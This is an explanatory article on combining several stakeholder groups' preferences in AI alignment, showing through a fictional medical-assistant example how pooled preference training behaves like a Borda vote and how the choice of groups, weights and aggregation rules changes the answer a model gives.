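# Combining the preferences of several stakeholder groups in a modular alignment policy

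## What a modular alignment policy is, and how pooled training merges groups

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want. For language models, the programs behind chat assistants, much of this work happens after the model has learned to predict text. Developers ask people to judge the model's answers, then adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. This works well when people agree, but a model can't satisfy everyone when they disagree. The training method then determines whose preferences the model follows, usually without anyone having chosen the method for that purpose.

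A modular alignment policy is an attempt to make explicit how a system settles differences between stakeholder groups. A policy, in the technical sense used here, is the rule by which a system turns a prompt or situation into an answer or action, usually by assigning a probability to each possible answer. A stakeholder group is a set of people whom developers treat as sharing preferences about how the system should behave. Developers keep a separate component, or module, for each group and combine the modules using a stated procedure called the aggregation rule. In pooled training, which is more common, developers fit one scoring model to everyone's feedback and keep no record of who gave it.

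### One question and three groups

Suppose a user asks a medical AI assistant whether to stop taking a medicine. The assistant can give a full answer (P), answer with a caution (Q), ask the user questions before giving any advice (R), or refer the user to a doctor (S). Three stakeholder groups each score these answers from 0 to 10. The example is fictional and lets us compare how different rules combine the same preferences.

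| Group | Weight | P: full answer | Q: with a caution | R: questions first | S: refer to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 45% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Clinicians | 35% | 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Carers | 20% | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The weights are each group's share of influence and, for now, also its share of the people who give feedback. We assume that everyone within a group agrees, which is never true of real groups, to keep the focus on conflict between groups. Patients like P best, clinicians prefer S, carers prefer R, and no group ranks Q first, but the user can receive only one reply.

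### Training from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much people are likely to like it. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In current practice, this is one stage of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results can be verified. What follows covers only the preference stage.

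People in this pipeline rarely give scores out of ten. An annotator, the person who supplies the feedback, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such picks into scores. It assumes that every answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that the chance of someone preferring y to z depends only on the gap between the two scores:

Pr(y preferred to z) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))] = σ(r(y) − r(z))

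Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the fitting step as a classification problem. Each recorded comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total. The formula includes the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the annotator.

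The last step trades reward against distance from the base policy, which is the model as it stood before alignment training:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

The KL divergence is the average of log(policy / base policy) over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The penalty stops the model from wandering into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. A larger β makes reward count for more. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the penalty itself, so their formulas contain reward/β.)

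The best policy has an exact form. Put both terms under one average, and the objective becomes −1/β times the average of log[policy / (base policy × exp(β × reward))]. Apart from a constant, this is minus 1/β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution proportional to base policy × exp(β × reward). A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are equal. So

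policy ∝ base policy × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to sum to 1. Direct preference optimization, the method Rafailov and colleagues propose, uses this formula to skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. It pursues the same objective, and it is just as blind to who made each comparison.

### Why the pooled score is a Borda score

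Suppose we pool the three groups' comparisons and fit one reward model to them. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and let the Borda score of y be the sum of p(y, z) over all other answers z. If the data contain every pair equally often and in unlimited supply, and the reward model can give each answer any score, then the fitted rewards provably rank the answers by Borda score.

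The total loss is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of −p(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z)). At its minimum the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

Borda(y) = sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Add ½ to both sides. On the right, ½ is σ(0), or σ(r(y) − r(y)), so the sum now runs over every answer including y itself:

Borda(y) + ½ = f(r(y)), where f(t) = sum over all answers z of σ(t − r(z))

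The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t, so one answer has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the proof's main equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for human-feedback training, using a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a minimum exists.

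In the worked example the pooled comparisons come out as follows.

| Answer | Preferred to P | Preferred to Q | Preferred to R | Preferred to S | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 35% | – | 80% | 65% | 1.80 |
| P | – | 65% | 45% | 65% | 1.75 |
| R | 55% | 20% | – | 65% | 1.40 |
| S | 35% | 35% | 35% | – | 1.05 |

Q ranks first, although 65% of people would choose P over Q in a two-way choice, because Q's advantage over R makes up for its loss to P. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda rule, which favors broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people.

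Solving the equations numerically gives rewards of about 0.31 for Q, 0.26 for P, −0.10 for R and −0.47 for S. The small gap between Q and P reflects a five-point difference in Borda score, and its effect on the final probabilities depends on β. If the base policy gives all four answers equal probability, Q and P end up at 33% and 31% when β = 1, 62% and 37% when β = 10, and 93% and 7% when β = 50. If the base policy is instead five times as likely to give P as Q, β has to exceed about 31 before Q becomes more likely than P.

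Real reward models are restricted because one set of parameters scores every answer to every prompt, so a change that improves one comparison can worsen another. For the simplest such case, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that in some populations every annotator prefers one answer to another but the fitted reward ranks the two in the opposite order. The Borda result is therefore best read as a description of the target of pooled training. Near-copies of an answer in the data can also shift the ranking, a weakness best discussed with voting.

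### What the single score hides

Pooled data do not record who disagreed. In this case 65% of the pooled choices favoured P over Q, but the figure would be the same if there were no groups and every annotator picked P about two times in three. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the annotator's identity "hidden context", information that affects the feedback but never reaches the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but a great loss to the students who needed the grant. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that examples on which annotators disagree are filtered out of alignment datasets, so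 disputed cases sometimes never reach training.

The Borda score also doesn't reflect how strongly people felt. Because the members of each group agree, the score in the example is a weighted count of the rivals each group ranks lower. For P, this is 0.45 × 3 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.75. The clinicians gave P a 1, but if they had given it 3.9, it would still have been their last choice and the Borda scores would have been the same. A weighted average of the original scores puts P ahead of Q, by 6.05 to 5.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit to ratings recovers exactly this average, so the choice between collecting ratings and collecting comparisons determines which answer wins. The average isn't obviously better. It would have protected the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences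 could be dangerous.

No developer here chose Borda as the rule for combining preferences. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe training losses in general as implicit aggregation rules. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) likewise observes that nobody writes down the rule that combines feedback from many annotators.

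Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on a real dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful reply to the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, where the test was to pick the more helpful answer, their accuracy was 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% respectively. The data combined two criteria rather than the preferences of two groups, but the mathematics is the same, and pooling produced a compromise that nobody had specified.

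They also tried a partial remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. The spread was wider on the pooled data, so the method did detect the conflict. When they judged answers by the low end of the spread, one version's jailbreak rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy. So pooled data can still show that people disagree about an answer, and roughly how much, but later processing can't recover which people disagree.

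### What makes a policy modular

A policy is modular here if each group has its own part, an explicit rule combines the parts, and developers can change one part alone. In the worked example, the clinicians' module would be whatever produces the row 1, 7, 4, 10. Anyone who knows the rule could work out the answer by hand from the three rows and object to it. If new prescribing guidance changed the clinicians' minds, developers would refit that row and leave the other two unchanged. Pooled training does not allow this because it produces no separate part for the clinicians.

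The plug-in design comes from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which pairs a large language model with smaller "community" models. By default there are six, each trained further on news or social media from the left, centre or right of US politics. Developers can add a model for a missing community without retraining the large model. The system can combine the models in several ways, not all of which pass the test above. One method uses an explicit rule, averaging the probabilities that the community models give each answer, with weights that someone has set. In another, the large model summarises the community models' comments. The community models are still separate and replaceable, but this method merges the groups at the last step, because how much each one counts depends on how the large model writes the summary, with no stated rule.

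*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the full definition. Its identifiable stakeholder models vote under a rule that outsiders can audit, which the paper contrasts with preferences "buried inside a single pooled reward model". However, the paper uses "modular" to mean that researchers can replace stages of its pipeline, such as learning rewards or selecting a jury, with better ones. A pipeline with replaceable stages can still pool its groups.

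Modularity also does not guarantee that every group is represented. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting the components cannot restore a perspective that is missing from all of them. If the carers were left out of the example, both remaining groups would prefer Q to R, so no sensible rule could choose R, whatever the weights. The output would give no sign that a third group existed.

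### Three things "not collapsing" can mean

Critics of pooled training often say that it collapses diverse preferences into one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to avoid this, each of which requires quite different behaviour.

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of views that a public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question, or a synthesis of them all. The medical assistant would explain the case for stopping, the reasons for caution and the view that only a doctor should decide. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

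Steerable pluralism means that the model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. The assistant gives R when asked to answer as the carers would wish, and S when asked to follow the clinicians. Someone has to decide which perspectives users can request, and broad labels encourage stereotypes.

Distributional pluralism means a model gives each answer as often as the population would. If people give their favourite answer, the assistant would answer P 45% of the time, S 35% and R 20%. It would never answer Q, which wins under pooled training.

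Sorensen and colleagues found signs that ordinary alignment training harms this last kind. They compared models' answers to survey questions with those of human populations, before and after alignment training, using a distance on which 0 means identical distributions. Against US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 (13B) and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma (7B). For GPT-3, it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42 on the same questions, and it fell on a personality questionnaire. These models are now old, and Sorensen and colleagues offered the claim as a hypothesis. Overton pluralism may fare better. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that it is compatible with standard training, because long conversational answers tend to include several perspectives.

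None of the three requires modules. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give Overton-style answers by itself. Modules also do not guarantee pluralism. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested the *Modular Pluralism* design on 1,649 health situations and measured what share of the relevant values each response reflected. With six of the seven language models they tried, the modular system covered fewer values than the model alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, it covered 22.3%, compared with 32.4% for the model alone. Community models built from political news may have little to add on medical questions. Their own method, which uses a language model to generate a set of stakeholder roles for each case, reached 44.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, but the roles are based on a model's representation of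 what stakeholders think and do not come from actual groups.

### One output all the same

A system that has to take a single action must still choose among the groups' preferences, whatever kind of pluralism it uses.

An Overton answer needs room for several views, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, and some actions leave no such room. If a reply tells the patient how to stop the medicine and adds that many clinicians would have insisted on a referral, the clinicians will still object that it told the patient how to stop. Steering works when the person asking is entitled to pick the perspective, but that entitlement is in dispute here, since the clinicians object to patients receiving P on request. Distributional pluralism holds across many conversations, but each user gets a single draw, so two patients with the same prescription and the same question could receive opposite advice.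 Sorensen and colleagues say this randomness is undesirable where behaviour needs tight control.

So a function has to combine the modules' outputs into one answer, or one probability for each answer. Sorensen and colleagues give the general form of this function in their discussion of benchmarks. Each member of a "jury" has a scoring function, and a welfare function combines the jury's scores into a single number. An adjustable parameter moves their welfare function from the plain average, which lets a large gain for one member outweigh a loss for another, to the lowest score, which depends only on the worst-off member. For the three groups, the weighted average selects P and the lowest-score rule selects R, whereas pooled training ranked Q first.

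## Choosing the groups, their weights and who sets the rule

Every calculation so far has used patients, clinicians and carers as the groups. That choice of groups can change the result as much as the choice of rule can. Developers make part of that choice when they decide whom to recruit and what to record about them.

### Ways to draw the groups

The worked example defines its groups by role. This suits a system with a narrow job, because a person's role largely determines what they stand to lose from a bad answer. For example, the patient takes the pills and the clinician is responsible for the prescription. Roles also have organisations, such as patient associations, that can inspect a module and ask for changes. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious set of roles.

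Demographic categories such as age, gender and ethnicity apply to almost any question. Researchers can use them to match a sample to a census, and auditors can use them to check whether the system serves one group worse than another. But a category may predict very little about what people want on a particular question. For example, two 40-year-old women can want quite different things from a medical assistant.

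Developers can also group stakeholders by culture, usually using country or language as a proxy. The rationale is that people who share laws and customs will share some expectations.

They can instead let an algorithm find clusters of people who made similar choices, and some methods learn reward models without naming any groups. Because members of a cluster tend to agree, one module can represent them fairly well, and nobody has to state their religion. However, people don't know which cluster they are in and can't easily object to its module. The clusters also depend on which answers the annotators saw. If they saw only P and Q, patients and carers would both choose P, so the algorithm would put them in one group and miss the carers' strong preference for R.

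### What 15,000 people preferred

Gaps of this kind are common. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers, one at each end of a value scale and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

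Most of the prompts tested one of two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" (emphasizing economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (emphasizing individual autonomy). In every country, people spread widely over both scales, with the largest number near the middle. The models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and an AI judge placed these on the same scales. In English, the answers from all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of the human scores reached the models' lowest scores on both scales.

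Some of the human spread is probably noise. If the prompts were split equally between the two scales, each person's position on a scale rested on about seven choices, and someone who chose at random would also tend to land near the middle. But noise doesn't explain why the models are all in one corner, and one module per country would still average over people who want different things. Clustering people by their positions on these two scales wouldn't obviously do better, because the positions are concentrated around a single centre, with no clear gaps between groups.

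Developers usually collect feedback by sampling several answers independently from a model and asking people to pick one, which hides much of this disagreement. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled this way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Making the choice of words more random didn't reliably add variety in values. Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling.

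They then tested whether models could learn a preference for each end of the two scales, using an AI judge in place of annotators. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers beat their original versions about as often as expected by chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on jointly written answers won roughly 70–90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether real annotators would be satisfied. It does show that a preference is very hard to learn if the candidate answers never differ on it.

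Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset records which annotator made each choice, unlike pooled data. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset with similar aims. At least ten annotators compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom about the same answers.

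### People in several groups, and people in none

A nurse who takes the medicine and also looks after an elderly parent belongs to all three groups in the example. If every module includes all of the nurse's feedback, the nurse counts three times. Developers can divide the nurse's weight among the modules, or ask which role the nurse is answering in. They can also make a separate group for each combination of attributes, but this soon leaves too few people in each group. The part of Community Alignment that is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity has 2,215 annotators. Dividing them by five countries, two genders and four age bands would leave about 55 people per group, even before dividing by ethnicity. When groups are based on roles, asking about the role seems best, since the nurse may want different things as a patient and as a professional.

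A module also has to combine its members' differing preferences into one row of scores. Suppose the patients' row is the average of two equal-sized groups. New patients score the four answers 10, 8, 8, 0, and long-term patients, who are tired of questions, score them 10, 4, 0, 0. The average is still 10, 6, 4, 0. With three modules, the lowest-score rule, also known as the maxmin rule, picks R, whose lowest score is 4. If each half has its own module, R's lowest score falls to 0 and the rule picks Q, whose lowest score is 2. The rule protects only groups that have their own module, so it didn't account for the long-term patients' dislike of R when their scores were averaged with the new patients' scores.

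Some stakeholders give no feedback at all. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone whom a system affects as a stakeholder, which can mean the public at large. In the example, this might include patients who wait longer for an appointment because the assistant refers so many others to doctors. They may never use the assistant, and without a module their weight is zero. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organisations or regulators could represent such people, but acknowledge that finding and empowering marginalised groups takes institutional work that a formal framework can't replace. They also put the decision whether to build the system at all ahead of every other decision. Someone who thinks no machine should advise on stopping a medicine can't express that by scoring P, Q, R and S.

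### Weights, and how the partition changes the winner

Weighting by population treats every person alike. The utilitarian rule, which picks the option with the highest weighted average, then chooses P with an average of 6.05, as before. But developers still have to say which population they mean, because the people who use the assistant are not the same as the people its answers affect. Pooled training in effect weights each group by the number of comparisons it supplies, so a group gains influence by answering more questions.

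Weighting by stake gives more influence to groups with more to lose. If the patient has dementia and a carer manages the pills, one might give carers 50%, patients 30% and clinicians 20%. R then scores higher than P, by 7.0 to 6.2. No dataset contains the right weights, so someone has to judge how much each group stands to lose, and every group has a reason to exaggerate its own stake.

Giving each module equal weight protects small groups, and it makes most sense when each group contributes a distinct kind of knowledge, whatever its size. When each group has a third of the weight, R wins with a score of 6.0, largely because the carers' weight rises from 20% to 33%. But whoever defines the groups can control the result. In the table, the utilitarian rule and everyone's scores stay the same, and only the list of equally weighted modules changes.

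| Modules, equally weighted | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, clinicians, carers | 5.67 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 3.33 | R |
| Patients split into two identical modules | 6.75 | 5.25 | 5.50 | 2.50 | P |
| Patients and carers merged into one module | 4.88 | 5.88 | 4.92 | 5.00 | Q |
| Clinicians split into doctors, nurses and pharmacists with identical scores | 3.80 | 5.80 | 5.20 | 6.00 | S |

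Any of the four answers can win depending on the partition, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The merged module uses the average score of its members, so patients count for more than carers within it. All of these partitions are plausible. A hospital could easily list doctors, nurses and pharmacists separately without intending to influence the outcome.

Population weights prevent this under the utilitarian rule. If each module reports its members' average score and its weight equals its share of the population, the weighted sum is the population average, however the population is divided. Two patient modules would have weights of 22.5% each, and P would stay at 6.05. Under the maxmin rule, splitting a group can still change the result, as the two halves of the patient group showed. A developer who prefers equal weights or the maxmin rule should therefore get the groups to agree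 on the list of modules first, and check whether the winner stays the same under a few other reasonable partitions.

### Whom to ask when feedback is scarce

Weights determine how much a module counts, but its accuracy depends on feedback, which is expensive. One way to save money is to ask people about some comparisons and let a language model guess the rest from a description of each person. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied how to spend a fixed number of human labels when the guesses are worse for some people than for others. They define person i's utility, Uᵢ, as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person's preferences. A human label has no error. Their method chooses which labels to buy so as to maximise

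sum over people i of wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

where ε is a positive constant (and a logarithm replaces the power when ρ = 0). The weight wᵢ allows for deliberate priorities. A parameter γ multiplies it for members of a group that the developer wants to favour, such as learners who like Socratic questioning in a teaching assistant. The exponent ρ expresses concern for people whom the labels currently represent badly. At ρ = 1 an improvement counts the same whoever receives it, and lower values favour people with low utility.

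The value of one more label is approximately proportional to the error it should remove, multiplied by wᵢ(Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ−1). With ε = 0.5 and ρ = −5, an improvement for someone with Uᵢ = 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as the same improvement for someone with Uᵢ = 0.90. Setting γ to 2 doubles the value of labels for the favoured group, so in this case the two aims have similar effects on the value of a label.

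Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average utility can leave a group below its minimum standard even when the budget is large enough for every group to meet its own. If the groups don't overlap, there are weights for which at least one of the best allocations at ρ = 1 meets every standard. This guarantee doesn't cover the nurse with three roles, because the nurse belongs to more than one group.

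They simulated the process on synthetic personas, with true labels for 20% of comparisons and a randomly chosen tenth of the personas as the favoured group. At ρ = 1, raising γ from 1 to 2 improved that group's utility by 9 to 10 percentage points, but it also directed over a third of the budget to them and lowered utility both on average and for the worst-represented people. When ρ was also lowered to −5, the group kept about 4 points of the gain and the overall average fell by at most 0.2 points.

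When Ding and colleagues trained models on these labels, the models closed 75–86% of the gap in average utility between training on AI guesses alone and training on true labels alone. The choice of which group to favour when collecting labels had little effect on the results. Across four combinations of γ and ρ in two of the datasets, each measure varied by at most 0.13 points, while the gain over choosing labels at random was at least 0.37. On this evidence, a developer who wants a group to count for more can't rely on collecting better feedback from it and has to set its weight in the aggregation rule.

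### Who may choose the rule

If nobody states an aggregation rule, a language model that must give a single answer will in effect choose the rule itself. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model received two people's ratings of five options and a request for a joint recommendation. In 1,200 of the cases, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings, the utilitarian and maxmin rules gave different results.

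When the request didn't mention a rule, the models recommended a single option in 93–98% of these cases. When the users said the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences, only one of 3,600 responses decided anyway. The others almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. When the users left the choice to the model, the models always made a recommendation.

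The models' recommendations varied a lot. When the prompt mentioned no rule and the ratings were invented, GPT's recommendation matched the utilitarian rule 95.5% of the time, Qwen's 59.2% and Claude's 43.9%. GPT's rate fell to 55.6% on film ratings. Explicit delegation changed the rates but did not make the models converge, and repeating an identical prompt changed the outcome in 8–20% of cases. But when Du told the models which rule to apply, they made no errors in 1,500 trials.

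Two people with numerical ratings are a much simpler case than three stakeholder groups, but the result is still a reason to be wary of designs in which a large model merges the modules' comments under no stated rule, as in one version of *Modular Pluralism*. The developer leaves the choice of rule to the model without knowing which rule it will apply, or whether it will apply the same one later. Naming the rule, or calculating the outcome outside the model, takes little effort.

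Bachmann and colleagues would let the people affected make these choices. They treat each stage of development, from data collection to training objectives, as a collective decision, and point out that group weights may need to differ between stages. They want the public to decide those weights too, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override public input with technical arguments.

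### A rule for choosing the rule

One objection is that someone must also choose the rule for the council's own votes. This is a practical problem in the worked example. Suppose the three groups vote on whether to use the utilitarian rule, the Borda rule of pooled training or the maxmin rule, knowing that these lead to P, Q and R respectively. If they care only about the outcome, 65% prefer the utilitarian rule to Borda, 80% prefer Borda to maxmin, and 55% prefer maxmin to the utilitarian rule. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, as they would in a vote on the answers themselves.

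One reply is to choose the rule before anyone knows which cases will arise. A group that expects to win some votes and lose others has reason to want a rule that treats the losing side tolerably. This works less well for a group like the carers, who can predict that they will nearly always be in the minority.

Another reply is to agree on principles first. Bachmann and colleagues recommend testing a rule against the axioms of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Du also cites *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2026), by Berker and colleagues, on using consistency to select one rule from several. Someone still has to choose the axioms or the test, so the regress remains. But people who disagree about P and R may well agree that nobody should gain influence by splitting a group in two, and that principle counts against giving each module equal weight.

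Countries face the same regress with their constitutions and live with it. They need a stopping point that most people accept, and good mathematics doesn't guarantee acceptance. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* treats legitimacy as a separate test, alongside the choice of criteria and the origin, measurement and aggregation of values, and argues that recent collective projects can fail that test.

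### How leading developers settle it now

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the core of it the "chain of command", under which the model should follow the instruction with higher authority when instructions conflict. Users and developers can change many defaults but not the hard safety rules.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It kept the same order of authority. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model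 Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

A chain of command has no group weights. If a hospital deploys the medical assistant and tells it to refer all such questions to a doctor, the patient gets S, however strongly patients prefer P. If the hospital gives no instruction, the patient can ask for P, within the safety rules. Carers can give instructions only when they are the ones typing. Under the Spec, the model should also consider the circumstances of people its work affects, but it has to judge how much they count.

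Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve them. The public has had some input through OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a set of contentious prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Like a pooled score, that average can't show whether the same people kept disagreeing. The project concentrated on shared preferences and left disagreements for later research. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, and the company didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

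In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that these participants had written and rated for each prompt. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary under one criterion and include relevant Islamic context under another. The condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and omits both of these. It pools preferences as combining scores does, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

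A document called *Claude's Constitution* is a crucial part of how Anthropic trains its Claude models, according to the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, and many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Anthropic has also consulted users on a much larger scale than OpenAI's survey. According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. A survey of people's hopes can inform a company's priorities, but it doesn't determine whose preference should win when patients want P and clinicians want S.

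## Building one module for each group

Once developers have chosen the groups and their weights, they need a module for each group that also works on thousands of questions the group's members have never seen. There are four main ways to build one.

| Module | Data needed | Cost of adding a group | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons by the group's members, usually thousands | New data and a training run | The score of any answer, but not the reasons for it |
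| Small language model or adapter | Texts the group has written, or its comparisons | A training run | The texts, and whatever the model writes |
| Written brief | A page or so of instructions | Drafting only | Every word, but not how a model will apply it |
| Weights on shared reward functions | Ten or more comparisons, once the shared functions exist | Fitting a few numbers | The score of any answer, but rarely the meaning of a weight |

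The most direct option is to train a separate reward model for each group. Developers sort the comparisons by group and run the Bradley–Terry fit once for each, so adding a group doesn't change the existing models. But each model usually needs thousands of comparisons, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. One person can't supply that many, but a group might. For example, 55 people making 67 comparisons each, the median in Community Alignment, would provide about 3,700.

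A written brief is a set of instructions that a large model reads before it answers or judges on the group's behalf. It is the only kind of module that a patients' association could amend line by line, but the model may apply it badly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

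Shenfeld and colleagues tested briefs that participants in the PRISM dataset had written for themselves. Answers based on these briefs beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while answers based on weights learned from ten comparisons did so 80.2% of the time. However, language models judged the answers in place of the participants and supplied much of the comparison data, which probably favoured the learned weights.

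### What a group writes and what it prefers

A language model tuned on a group's texts learns something different from what a reward model learns. *Modular Pluralism* starts each community model from Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trains it to predict the next word in that community's documents, without any member of the community judging answers. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small set of corrections to them, called an adapter.

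The resulting model writes roughly as the community does, so it is useful for producing comments on the group's behalf. It is a weaker guide to what the group wants from an assistant. Members of a patients' forum may mostly swap stories about stopping their pills, yet prefer an assistant that answers like a careful pharmacist. A sentence can be likely in a group's texts without the group liking it. The posts also overrepresent the most active members, who write most of them.

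The choice of training texts also matters. The default community models in *Modular Pluralism* were trained on political texts, and they helped most with political groups. When large models predicted the most common survey answer of a given US group, adding the community models made accuracy 12.8% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative for groups defined by party, compared with 8.9% higher on average.

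One big advantage of texts is that they exist for groups nobody has surveyed. Where comparisons are available, developers can instead train the same kind of adapter on them with direct preference optimization, and the module then learns what the group prefers. Either kind of tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the group, so developers have to test for side effects.

### Shared reward functions with a few weights per group

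Low-rank reward modelling assumes that people differ mainly in how much they care about a short list of things. All groups share K reward functions, φ₁ to φ_K, and each person or group i has K weights:

reward of answer y for i = wᵢ₁φ₁(y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(y) + … + wᵢ_Kφ_K(y)

In matrix algebra, a large table is "low-rank" if it can be rebuilt from a few underlying rows. Here, the table has a row for each person and a column for each answer. In one recent implementation, the underlying language model summarises each answer as 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward model needs 4,096 weights, whereas with K = 8 a new person needs only eight.

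Nobody has to say what the shared functions measure. Training finds the functions and the weights together by maximising a joint likelihood:

sum over people i, and over the comparisons made by i, of log σ(wᵢ · [φ(winner) − φ(loser)])

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is the Bradley–Terry objective with an index for the person, and if everyone had the same weights it would reduce to pooled training. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, divide each person's sum by the number of comparisons that person made, so that the most active annotators don't dominate the shared functions.

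Fitting the weights and functions jointly is difficult because they are multiplied together, which creates many local optima. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by a low-rank one. They also penalise large weights.

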